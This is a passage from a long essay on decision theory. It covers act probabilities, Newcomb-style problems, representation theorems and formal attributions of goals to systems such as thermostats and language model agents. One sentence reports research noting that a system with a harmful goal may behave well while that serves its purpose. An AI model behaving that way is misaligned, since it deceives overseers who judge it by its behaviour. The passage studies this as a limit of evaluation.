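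The exchange then turned to two harder cases. One is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But once the agent sees tails, an austere model no longer includes heads, and paying just costs $100. If the game is played only once, the agent has no later choice to learn about.

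In the other case, transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into two boxes, one of which contains $1,000. The other contains a million dollars if a predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, and is otherwise empty. The reader asked whether an austere agent would get no more than $1,000 the first time, and then learn that a different way of deciding pays better. That seems plausible if the game is repeated. To get the million in a single game, the agent would have to commit to leaving the $1,000 before it looks, while it still thinks the second box could be full or empty. An austere agent can do this. But once it has seen the million, its model no longer includes the possibility that the box is empty, so that risk can't be a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

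## Can an agent have beliefs about its own choices?

Richness concerns what a model must include, such as the walker's proposition "I will take the umbrella". Savage's framework assigns this proposition no probability, because only events have probabilities and every event in the umbrella example is a set of weather states. The walker could take the umbrella in any weather, so no set of weather states is equivalent to the proposition.

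The same goes for anything the choice affects. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, points out that if an agent has a probability for an event E that depends on whether it performs act A, the probability of the act follows:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not A)]

The smoker thinks a long life has a probability of 0.8 if she quits and 0.6 if she doesn't. If her overall probability of a long life were 0.65, her probability of quitting would have to be (0.65 − 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.25. A model that assigns no probability to her quitting therefore can't assign one to her living long.

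In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, "I will quit" is a proposition with a probability, like "it will rain". This suits an agent that is part of the world it models, because its choices have causes and effects there, and others try to predict them. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. He can't assign a probability to her worrying unless he assigns one to his going to Iraq.

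### Putting the agent into Savage's states

Savage's states can describe many facts about the smoker, such as how her body responds to tobacco or how forgetful she is, but not the choice she is making now. A defender of Savage therefore can't fully answer the objection by replying that states may describe anything, including the agent.

Suppose we divide each kind of weather in two, according to whether the walker takes the umbrella. This gives six states, three of which make up the event "I take the umbrella". But a Savage act must assign a consequence to every state, so the act of leaving the umbrella at home would need a consequence even in states where the walker takes it. The act also must not affect the states' probabilities, but taking the umbrella rules out three of the six. And with four consequences, the walker would have to rank 4⁶ = 4,096 acts instead of 64.

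Spohn discusses a subtler redescription, due to Fishburn, in which each state specifies what would happen under every available act. The states that describe how the smoker's body would respond to smoking are examples. But she could quit or smoke in any of these states, so "I will quit" still isn't an event. Spohn is also reluctant to assign probabilities to claims about what would happen if someone acted differently.

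The defender could instead treat Savage's functions as bets rather than as things the agent can do. One such bet would pay £10 if the walker takes the umbrella and nothing otherwise. The walker's preferences among such bets might show how likely they think they are to take it. But the walker can make sure of winning this bet by taking the umbrella, which is why some philosophers deny that agents have probabilities for their own choices at all.

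### Betting on what one will do

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people choosing between options don't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that they don't give them probabilities at all. Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis. It covers only a person's own probabilities for the choice they are currently making, so other people can still predict that choice, and Levi allows agents to predict their own later choices.

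The main argument for the strong thesis starts from the usual way of measuring probabilities. If someone would pay up to 45p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, their betting rate for rain is 0.45, and we take this to be their probability. Now consider a diner who prefers white wine to red, and would order red only if she gained more than £4 by it. She should accept a bet that costs £10 and pays £15 if she orders red, because she can then order red and gain £5. She should refuse one that costs £4 and pays £6, because it would gain her only £2. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, but her willingness to bet depends on the net gain, so she has no betting rate for ordering red. Spohn concludes that she has no probability for it either.

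Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the option the agent prefers. If the bet pays £10 when the diner orders white, she can accept it and order white, so she loses nothing by paying any price up to £10. Her betting rate is then 1, and if this is her probability, she is certain that she will order white. But Levi holds that an option is available to someone only if she regards it as a serious possibility. Red would then be unavailable, and rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her options. He grants that she could consistently have them, provided she didn't use them to evaluate bets, but thinks they would then be useless to her.

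Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't show that one is willing to do either alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but she shouldn't accelerate if she might fail to change lanes. Likewise, a diner who has any doubt about which wine she will order shouldn't pay £10 for a bet on her order that might win £10. Levi answers that she controls both the order and the bet, which leaves no room for doubt. If she considers the bet separately, he says, she is no longer deliberating about the wine.

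Even if Levi is right about what the diner would pay, it doesn't follow that her betting rate is her probability. Hájek is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake pounding his pillow. The bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. He and Rabinowicz conclude that we should stop equating probabilities with betting rates, at least when a bet can affect the event it is about. This seems a better response than denying that the diner has any idea what she will order. (Hájek also rejects Levi's account of availability, since someone who is certain that she won't order red is still able to.)

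### Measuring the probability without changing it

Rabinowicz describes a betting arrangement that would not interfere with the choice. The diner agrees on a price before she learns whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose she gives red a probability of 0.3, and the bet pays £10 if she orders it. At a price of £4, buying the bet is worth 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −£1 to her, and selling it is worth £1. At £3, both are worth nothing. If she has no idea whether she will buy or sell, and judges the arrangement by the lower of the two expected values, she will agree only to £3, which reveals her probability. She also has no reason to change her order, because she doesn't know whether ordering red would win her money or lose it. But Rabinowicz admits that the method is impractical, since any hint about whether she will buy or sell would give her one.

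In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the observer can instead ask the diner which news she would prefer. Suppose the observer has chosen one of the desirability scales that fit the diner's other preferences. On this scale, "I order white" is worth 4, "I order red" is worth 0, and "I order one or the other" is worth 2.8. By the averaging formula, the diner must think there is a 70% chance that she will order white, given that she orders one or the other. No money depends on her answers, so they give her no incentive to order one rather than the other.

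Spohn argues that we can't infer the probability of an act from someone's preferences. That is true if we know only the diner's preference between white and red, but her ranking of the disjunction adds the missing information. Spohn would reply that if acts have no probabilities, a disjunction of acts has no expected utility, so she can't rank it. The strong thesis therefore conflicts with Bolker's theorem, which requires her to rank every possible proposition. Rabinowicz suggests that an evidential theory could still work if some propositions had no probability. To compare white with red, the diner needs only the probabilities of the consequences given each choice, and she might have these without a probability for the choice itself. But an observer could then no longer use Bolker's theorem as it stands to derive her beliefs.

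### Are such probabilities any use?

Spohn argues more simply that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is. Probabilities for acts therefore play no role in a decision, and there is no point in attributing them to anyone. They might even seem dangerous, because the diner could use them to reason, absurdly, "I will probably order red, so I should." *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes the reply that this reasoning is always fallacious, but that we don't need to ban the probabilities to prevent it. It is enough to keep an act's own probability out of the calculation of its expected utility.

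An agent may also have a belief even if it is useless for the decision at hand. Hájek quotes Elliott, who compares such beliefs with utilities for events. Savage's walker can decide about the umbrella without considering whether rain would be good or bad in itself, but may still have a view on that. Assigning a probability to an act may also save some effort. Rabinowicz suggests that someone can reasonably spend less time thinking about an option that looks unattractive if they think they are unlikely to choose it.

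The ban also has odd results. Suppose that in the afternoon the diner gives red a probability of 0.3, based on what she usually orders. According to the strong thesis, she loses this probability when she opens the wine list, although she has learned nothing that casts doubt on her evidence. She couldn't even judge that she is less likely to order red followed by port than to order red.

Hájek discusses Huw Price's argument that, from the agent's own point of view, there is no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that the agent knows her past choices at least as well as anyone else, and may also notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. He credits Joyce with the idea that her intention can be better evidence than either. Price has since suggested that people may have probabilities for their options while deliberating, but that these are "muted" and don't guide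 the decision. If the diner can still report these probabilities, they would be enough for an observer who only wants to know what she expects to do.

### Two rules for the twins

Probabilities for acts bear differently on different decision rules. In Broome's twin prisoners' dilemma, introduced earlier, the woman's payoffs are:

| | Her twin is nice | Her twin is nasty |
|---|---|---|
| She is nice | 5 | 0 |
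| She is nasty | 7 | 1 |

If she is 90% sure that the twins will make the same choice, being nice has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty has a desirability of 1.6, so she should be nice under an evidential rule. Under a causal rule she should be nasty, because that gets her 2 more if her twin is nice and 1 more if her twin is nasty.

Broome thinks the evidential rule confuses evidence with causes. He also thinks similar situations are common. For example, a worker may think that if she joins a union, many of her colleagues probably will too, because they are much like her. But if she cares only about herself, she does better to let them join while she enjoys the benefits without paying dues.

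Another of his examples is a government deciding whether to expand the money supply when the public usually predicts what it will do. Expanding it will probably lead to inflation, because people will have expected it, while holding it steady will probably change nothing. The evidential rule therefore favours holding it steady. But if people already expect no expansion, expanding would increase employment, and if they expect expansion, holding it steady would cause a depression, so expanding has the better result whatever they expect.

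A follower of Savage can apply a causal rule to the twins by treating the other twin's acts as states. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a formula that also works when acts are propositions:

U(A) = the sum over all K of P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full description of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. The woman has two to consider: her twin will be nice whatever she does, or nasty whatever she does. Both rules use the four payoffs in the table, but they weight them differently. The evidential rule uses the probability of each hypothesis given the act, so that a nice twin has a weight of 0.9 if the woman is nice and 0.1 if she is nasty. Joyce's rule uses the same weight for both acts. If she gives her twin's being nice a probability q, then:

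U(nice) = q × 5 + (1 − q) × 0 = 5q

U(nasty) = q × 7 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + 6q

Being nasty is better by 1 + q, whatever q is.

But to find q, she may need a probability for her own act. If she thinks she will be nice with probability r, then q = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.8r. Hájek argues that causal decision theory, too, therefore needs probabilities for acts.

In the twins' case, r affects how much better it is to be nasty, but not which act is better. In "Death in Damascus", which Rabinowicz mentions, it can affect both. A fugitive can hide in Damascus or Aleppo, and a pursuer who predicts his choice with 90% accuracy is already waiting in the predicted city. If the fugitive thinks he is 70% likely to go to Damascus, the probability that the pursuer is there is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so a causal rule favours Aleppo. But as he inclines towards Aleppo, he has to think it more likely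 that the pursuer is there, and Damascus begins to look better. The probability of his act therefore affects the probabilities in Joyce's formula, even though it doesn't appear in the formula itself.

Hájek describes a theory by Brian Skyrms that treats deliberation as a process of this kind, in which the agent keeps revising the probabilities of its options based on their expected utilities. The fugitive could settle at a 50% probability for each city, at which point neither looks better. An observer who modelled him without probabilities for his own acts would have trouble explaining why he kept changing his mind.

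### What a nasty choice reveals

Suppose an observer knows the woman's payoffs, sees her act nastily, and wants to find out how similar she thinks the twins are. If she thinks they will match with probability m, then:

des(nice) = 5m

des(nasty) = 7(1 − m) + m = 7 − 6m

Being nice has the higher desirability if m is greater than 7/11, or about 0.64. An observer who assumes that she chooses the more desirable act must therefore conclude from her being nasty that m is at most 7/11. This is wrong if she is a causal reasoner who puts m at 0.9. With these payoffs, a causal reasoner would be nasty whatever she thought about her twin, so the observer can't infer anything about m from her choice.

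If the woman is nice, an observer who assumes the evidential rule will attribute her choice to her beliefs and conclude that m is at least 7/11. One who assumes a causal rule can't explain her choice with these payoffs, and may suspect that she cares about her twin. Valuing each unit of her twin's payoff at more than 0.4 of her own would be enough to explain it. At a weight of exactly 0.4, if her twin is nice, being nice is worth 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7 to her, the same as being nasty. If her twin is nasty, being nice is worth 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, and being nasty is worth only 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. Any greater weight makes being nice the better choice in both cases.

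Broome distinguishes two senses of "prefer" that can help separate these explanations. In the decisional sense, people prefer what they ought to choose, while in the valuational sense, they prefer what would be better for them. The woman can prefer being nasty in the first sense and being nice in the second, since she would have good reason to be pleased to learn that she was going to be nice.

An observer who is confident that the payoffs capture everything the agent cares about could ask her whether she would rather learn that she will be nice or that she will be nasty. If she says nice, m must be greater than 7/11. If she then acts nastily, she isn't following the evidential rule. The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem is safer to apply to her answers about news than to her choices, because her choices also depend on her decision rule, but the observer then has to rely on what she says.

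The valuational sense is the one that suits the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, and Broome argues that causal decision theory can't recognise it. He accepts that valuations must eventually help people decide, but the connection need not be immediate. A government may have to work out how good its options are for people before it chooses one, and the relevant sense of "good" may differ from the one that guides those people's own choices. If the government judged the twins' welfare by their choices, it would favour an outcome that gives each twin 1 over one that gives each 5.

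## When does a fitting representation show what an agent wants?

If an observer finds probabilities and utilities that fit every preference a walker has, then the walker behaves as if they were maximising expected utility with those numbers. But the walker may not have the beliefs and desires that the numbers describe. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes taking on Moriarty's beliefs and utilities while keeping his own preferences. An observer who relied on a representation theorem would still, wrongly, attribute Holmes's old beliefs and utilities to him.

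### Beliefs that break the laws of probability

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences which fit expected utility also fit degrees of belief that aren't probabilities, if the agent combines them with utilities by a different rule. Take the walker who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and whose utilities are 10 for being dry and unburdened, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 0 for getting wet. Now multiply each probability by 9 and add 1. Rain gets 6.4 and dry weather gets 4.6. These add up to 11, although something certain gets only 10, so they break the laws of probability. The new rule multiplies each utility by its degree of belief, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results:

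Leave the umbrella: (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36

Take the umbrella: (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45

Each total is nine times the expected utility, which was 4 for leaving it and 5 for taking it. The same holds for every other act, so we can't tell from the walker's preferences which kind of belief the walker has.

Zynda's example may be only a change of scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, compares it with measuring length. Planks of 2 and 3 metres make 5 metres when laid end to end. If we write each length as 10 to the power of its metres, the same planks measure 100 and 1,000, and we multiply to get 100,000. The draft proposes a test for when two decision theories describe the same psychology. A fixed formula must translate each belief and each utility in one theory into its counterpart in the other, beliefs and utilities must still vary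 independently, and the preferences must come out the same. Zynda's example passes, since a probability of 0.6 always becomes 6.4.

Other examples fail the test. Suppose a second walker thinks rain 70% likely, but treats a 30% chance as if it were 40% and a 70% chance as if it were 60%. Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to this walker too, and the two walkers agree about every act whose outcome depends only on whether it rains. Their minds still differ, because the second has an attitude to risk that the first lacks. (With Savage's endless coin tosses, the second walker's degrees of belief could no longer be probabilities, but they could still differ from the first walker's.) The farmer who thinks drought unlikely but needs money more in a drought also differs from the one who thinks drought as likely as not. £10 has two utilities for the former, depending on whether there is a drought,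 and only one for the latter, so no formula translates between the two accounts.

The two accounts of the job applicant also fail. The first observer gives "either post" and "rejection" the same probability, 0.5, while the second gives them 0.75 and 0.25, so no fixed formula can convert the first observer's probabilities into the second's. An observer who thinks the applicant has real beliefs must therefore treat the accounts as rival hypotheses about her, and the same goes for the farmer. The Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker frameworks leave different questions of this kind open.

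Zynda concluded instead that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those shared by all the belief functions that fit. In practice, that leaves little more than a ranking of propositions by confidence. Meacham and Weisberg object that how much more confident a person is in one proposition than in another is also a real feature of their beliefs. People need no thought to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they need a little to choose between Bush and Cheney being aliens. The first choice is easier partly because the gap in confidence is larger, and a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are.

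### Fact or definition?

An observer needs a further premise to infer what an agent believes and wants from a representation of its preferences. The premise is that if a unique pair of probabilities and utilities represents the agent's preferences, that pair describes the agent's beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this Representation Accuracy, a name they take from the philosopher David Christensen. They argue that it is unjustified as a factual claim and uninteresting as a definition.

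The claim that actual people maximize expected utility conflicts with how they behave. Many of us would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could count the pleasure of a bargain as part of utility, but if utility has to include every impulse and habit, it becomes whatever is left of preference once we take out belief. Claiming only that expected utility is a good approximation doesn't help much either, because psychologists have other theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, that predict people's choices better.

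The claim might still hold for agents who obey all the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has met such an agent, and that an agent could obey the axioms in many ways. It could have state-dependent utilities, or follow some other rule that happens to produce the right preferences. They compare the claim to saying that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which there is no evidence for or against.

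The alternative is to define beliefs and utilities as whatever numbers the representation theorem yields. People who violate the axioms then have no beliefs or utilities. Anyone who has them automatically maximises expected utility, so advice to maximise it is empty. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the old whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. His behaviour fits the utilities of a puritan. On this definition those are his utilities, so he has made no mistake.

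Someone could fall back on the weaker claim that people should act as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this only repeats the original demand that people's preferences obey the axioms. Their answer is convincing against people who use the theorems to justify expected utility. It is less damaging to an observer who wants to predict choices, since an "as if" representation may be enough for that. But such a representation isn't enough to predict what an agent will do when its beliefs change, because that depends on which beliefs it had.

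### Definition, evidence and simplicity

If we define beliefs by preferences, as Savage did, all the accounts above are different notations for the same preferences, and the observer can't be wrong in choosing among them. But then the two farmers have the same beliefs, even though one expects a normal year and the other doesn't. We also couldn't say that an emotion had kept someone from acting on a belief, as with the people Meacham and Weisberg mention who know that cockroaches are harmless but still leave the room to avoid one.

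A realist holds that beliefs are states that help to cause preferences, and looks for evidence of them beyond those preferences, such as what people say or how long they hesitate. The theorems that add a confidence ranking suit this view. Christensen instead linked beliefs to preferences through a norm that anyone more confident of one event than another ought to prefer that a prize depend on the first. Meacham and Weisberg reply that countless belief functions that aren't probabilities rank events in the same order as a probability function, and so satisfy the norm too. An observer who trusts people to obey the norm can learn from their bets which events they are more confident of, but needs more to learn how confident they are.

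Simplicity is another reason to favour the usual account. It is a good reason to use probabilities rather than Zynda's numbers, since that is a choice of notation, like choosing to measure in metres. But it is only weak evidence about which of the two walkers' rules an agent follows, because that is a psychological fact. An observer might reasonably start with the first walker's rule, which has no adjustment for risk, but should give it up if more detailed bets fit the second rule better. According to the psychological research that Meacham and Weisberg cite, this has already happened with human beings.

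### Starting from beliefs and values

If the theorems can't justify expected utility, another argument might. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts with probabilities and utilities and works out which preferences an agent ought to have. The first principle is that one act is better than another if it has a better outcome in every state. Easwaran then adds rules about when to be indifferent between acts. Under one of these rules, an act stays equally good if it gains a certain amount of utility in some states and loses the same amount in other, equally probable states.

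The trade-off rule implies that the walker should prefer taking the umbrella to leaving it. Suppose there are five equally likely cases, two dry and three rainy, in which leaving the umbrella is worth 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0. Moving 4 from each dry case to a different rainy case gives 6, 6, 4, 4 and 0. Moving 2 more from each dry case to the last rainy case gives 4 in all five. By the rule, the walker should be indifferent at every step, so leaving the umbrella is as good as getting 4 in every case. Taking it is better because it is worth 5 in every case.

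The walker's other preferences played no part in this. Easwaran uses Savage's acts, including many that nobody could perform, but requires only that there be facts about how the agent ought to rank them. Different acts can also have different sets of states, since whether a coin lands heads may be settled only if someone tosses it. A theorist who sympathises with the common choices in Allais's example could drop the trade-off rule and keep the rest. Jones has made a mistake after all, because his act frustrates some of his desires.

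The argument derives preferences from beliefs and values, but an observer has to infer beliefs and values from preferences, and many combinations of them can lead to the same preferences. The observer can propose a hypothesis about the walker's beliefs and values, derive what the walker should prefer and compare that with what they do, but still needs a reason to choose this hypothesis over others that fit.

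### What a thermostat might want

All these arguments start from preferences, but a thermostat or a robot may have no preferences to report, in which case we can only observe its behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask when such a system behaves as if it had beliefs and a goal. The term "intentional stance" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we often predict things best by treating them as agents.

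McGregor and colleagues first describe the system as a map from inputs to outputs. At each step, the system produces an output, perhaps at random, and receives an input. Each output may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, a thermostat might receive the reading "cold" or "warm" each minute and switch a heater on or off. The description leaves out the system's inner workings but covers how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows this full description.

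Next, the observer imagines an environment that receives the system's outputs and returns inputs, along with a signal of success or failure that the system can't see. The system is optimal for this environment if no other way of behaving would have a higher chance of at least one success. If it is optimal, the observer may attribute the environment to the system as a description of what the system believes and is trying to achieve, even if its real surroundings are quite different.

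Suppose an observer interprets a thermostat by imagining a room with a heater, where success means that a visitor finds the room comfortable. Switching the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm" may well be optimal. But the observer could also imagine that the device blows cold air and that success means an uncomfortable visitor. In that environment, the same behaviour chills a cold room further and leaves a warm one stuffy. This second interpretation combines the opposite goal with a false belief about the heater. In inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a goal from behaviour, researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that they know the environment.

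The attributed beliefs can change with experience. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an environment fits the system now, an updated version will fit it after the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it assumes success hasn't happened yet, even if it has. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of having already succeeded and moved to place X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it is in place Y, where only action B brings success. The system can't tell where it is, but one success is enough, so it should choose B, as if it were certain of being in Y. An observer who took that apparent certainty as the system's actual belief would think it had misjudged the odds. Ordinary Bayesian updating also works if the observer redescribes the environment so that success can happen only once.

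### Every system has a goal, of sorts

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. If success doesn't depend on what the system does, all behaviour is optimal, including that of a thermostat that switches at random.

A stricter requirement is that some environment makes the system's behaviour the only optimal one, so that an observer who knew its goal and beliefs could work out what it would do. They prove that all deterministic systems meet this requirement and no others do. Suppose a thermostat switches the heater on at random half the time. Its chance of success is the average of its chances with the heater on and with it off, so at least one of those options is as good as choosing at random. If the random thermostat is optimal, a deterministic one is too, so the random behaviour is never the only optimal one. For any deterministic system,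 we can imagine an environment in which it has no chance of success if it does anything else.

The second result depends on comparing the system with every possible alternative. A driver who must take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether she has passed the first, will take the wrong exit if she always turns off and miss both if she never does. Tossing a coin at each exit gives her a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of taking the right one, which is the best anyone can do without a memory. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, uses a version of this problem to show that random behaviour can be uniquely optimal among systems with limited abilities.

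McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the environments that fit one system can be of very different kinds, unlike the representations that Savage's and Bolker's theorems yield. They also acknowledge that nothing in their framework makes one attribution better than another, and they doubt that behaviour alone can distinguish agents from everything else.

### What makes an attribution informative

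Only someone who already knows everything the thermostat will do can describe the environment that punishes every deviation. Real observers have seen a small part of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest, so that description doesn't help them. "It keeps the room comfortable" is useful because it lets them predict what the thermostat will do in rooms and seasons they haven't seen, and because those predictions could be wrong.

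The AI researcher Matt MacDermott and colleagues use this idea to measure how far a system is directed at a goal, based on how well the hypothesis that it is pursuing the goal predicts its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the definition on a mouse in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is as good as any other, so a wandering mouse looks no different from one searching for cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, any behaviour is a perfect way of reaching the black hole. In both cases, success doesn't depend on what the mouse does. The measure gives a score of zero for goals that the system can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether this covers the black hole depends on how one models it.

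Some researchers raise a harder question about how specific a goal is. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? We can rule out some answers by swapping the cheese for another food, or by putting it where the mouse can't eat it until tomorrow. No finite number of tests will leave exactly one answer, but that is true of most hypotheses. Their conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively therefore seems too strong.

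Failure in a new situation is also hard to interpret. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system may fail because it lacks the ability, not the goal. A system with a harmful goal may also behave well while that serves its purpose. They cite a proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that differences between a system's internal picture of the world and its real environment limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

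An attribution should also save effort compared with a description of the mechanism. For a thermostat the saving is small, because "it closes the circuit below 18 degrees" is as short as any explanation based on comfort and lets us predict more, including what happens if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. For a chess program, "it is trying to win" lets a good player anticipate many moves that would take an enormous calculation to derive from the code. Dennett thought that treating something as an agent is much more useful for some systems than for others, and McGregor and colleagues name this as the main thing missing from their framework.

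Evidence from inside a system can help when its behaviour doesn't settle what it wants. The two stories about the thermostat differ over what it believes the heater does. A simple thermostat has no internal state that stands for the heater's effect, so there may be no fact about which story is right. A more complex system may have such a state. Arghal and colleagues looked for states of this kind in a language model moving through a grid, and compared its moves with where it seemed to locate itself and the goal. Such comparisons could help distinguish a system that is mistaken about the world from one that wants something else.

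Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can find goals. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse seeks cheese but is aware only of seeking something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. But separately trained networks can perform the same task with very different weights, so this result is only weak evidence about whether researchers can interpret the activity of a single network whose behaviour they can also observe.

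### What the choice of framework changes

Both Savage's framework and the Jeffrey–Bolker framework allow trivial attributions, on which a thermostat maximises expected utility whatever it does. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an observer can give a high desirability to "the heater goes on after a cold reading", and in Savage's, the observer can write the heater's setting into the consequences.

The choice matters more when a system's behaviour is evidence about something it doesn't affect. McGregor and colleagues' framework resembles Savage's here, because the attributed environment contains no beliefs about what the system itself will do. System and environment also act at the same moment, so neither can respond to the other's current action. Suppose the woman with the twin is nice. An observer using their framework could say that she cares about her twin, or that she thinks he will respond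 to her act later, but not that she takes her own niceness as a sign of his. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework also allows this last explanation, which could apply to software, since several copies of a program may face the same decision.

In either framework, an observer can avoid empty attributions by deciding beforehand what the utilities may depend on. If the observer says that the thermostat cares only about the visitor's comfort and knows what its equipment does, we can test this by replacing the heater with a cooler and giving the thermostat time to detect the change. If it still switches the cooler on whenever the room is cold, the observer was wrong.

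## Can a limited set of human choices reveal beliefs and values?

Savage's and Bolker's theorems both require a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects, but an experimenter usually has a few dozen answers from each person. A finite list of choices also can't contradict certain axioms, such as Savage's P6, which requires that the world can be divided into small enough pieces. Economists have therefore devised tests for finite sets of choices, which show whether a person's choices could have come from maximising some utility function, or some expected utility.

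### Choosing from a budget

The economist Sydney Afriat proved the basic result in 1967. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper with £10 buys two apples and four pears. The next week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and he spends £10 on four apples and two pears. Each week he turned down the other week's basket, which would have cost only £8. If he always wants more fruit, no single utility function fits both purchases.

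The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a longer chain of baskets. Afriat's theorem states that a set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous utility function that increases with every good fits all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that many functions may fit the same purchases.

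Most people contradict themselves a little if they make enough choices, so Afriat also devised a measure of how inconsistent they are. We shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. The shopper's budgets would have to shrink from £10 to £8, at which point neither rejected basket would leave him any money to spare. His score is therefore 0.8, which means he may have wasted up to 20% of his money by being inconsistent.

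### Adding beliefs

Afriat's test doesn't involve probabilities. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the corresponding test for subjective expected utility. Their agent buys assets that each pay out in one state of the world. They assume the agent is risk averse, so each extra pound in a given state adds no more utility than the one before.

Suppose a rain token pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and a dry token pays £1 if it doesn't. Rain tokens cost £1 and dry tokens £2, and a walker spends £6 on two of each. Later both kinds cost £1, and the walker spends £8 on eight rain tokens. These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the walker couldn't have afforded eight rain tokens the first time, but they don't fit subjective expected utility.

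In the first purchase, the last £1 spent on dry tokens must have been worth at least as much as another £1 spent on rain tokens, or the walker would have bought rain tokens with it instead. In the second, dry tokens are half the price and the walker has none, so the first £1 spent on them would be worth at least twice as much as that last £1 was. The eighth rain token is worth no more than a third would have been in the first purchase. So in the second purchase the walker should have moved at least £1 from rain tokens to dry tokens, whatever probability the walker gives rain, and even if money is worth more in one kind of weather than in the other.

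The general test relies on the same idea. If an agent buys an amount x of the token for state s, then, provided the utility function is smooth,

P(s) × u′(x) = λ × price,

where u′(x) is the extra utility of a little more money in that state and λ measures what another pound is worth to the agent at the time of the purchase. The observer knows only x and the price. But the observer can compare amounts in pairs, with the larger amount first, and choose the pairs so that each state and each purchase comes first as often as it comes second. The unknown probabilities and values of λ then cancel out. Since u′ is never higher for a larger amount, multiplying the price ratios together must give 1 or less. For the walker, eight rain tokens go with two rain tokens, and two dry tokens go with none. The prices give

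(1 / 1) × (2 / 1) = 2,

so the walker fails. Echenique and Saito prove that a set of purchases fits subjective expected utility with risk aversion if and only if no such product exceeds 1, and that a computer can check this efficiently.

Now suppose a second walker spends £6 on 3 rain tokens and 1.5 dry tokens when rain tokens cost £1 and dry tokens cost £2. When the prices are swapped, this walker buys 1.5 rain tokens and 3 dry tokens. We check two products, one comparing amounts of the same token across purchases and the other comparing the two tokens within each purchase. Both are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the second walker passes.

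### What a pass leaves open

The second walker's purchases fit any probability of rain from 1/3 to 2/3. For example, suppose each pound gives the walker 6 units of utility up to £1.50, 3 units between £1.50 and £3, and 1.5 units after that. The walker would then make these purchases whether the probability of rain was 0.4 or 0.6. The purchases also fit a utility equal to the logarithm of money and a probability of 0.5, because the walker should then spend half the budget on each kind of token.

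More purchases can narrow the range. If both tokens cost £1 and the walker bought four rain tokens and two dry ones, the probability of rain would have to be between 1/2 and 2/3. But this assumes that money is worth the same in any weather. Without that assumption, we can rescale the utilities as we did for the farmer, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1 will fit.

Passing the test may not even show that the walker has a single probability for rain. Under a rule called maxmin expected utility, an agent considers several probability functions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across them. Echenique and Saito prove that with two states and two purchases, this rule fits exactly the same data as subjective expected utility. With more purchases, the two rules can fit different data.

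### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

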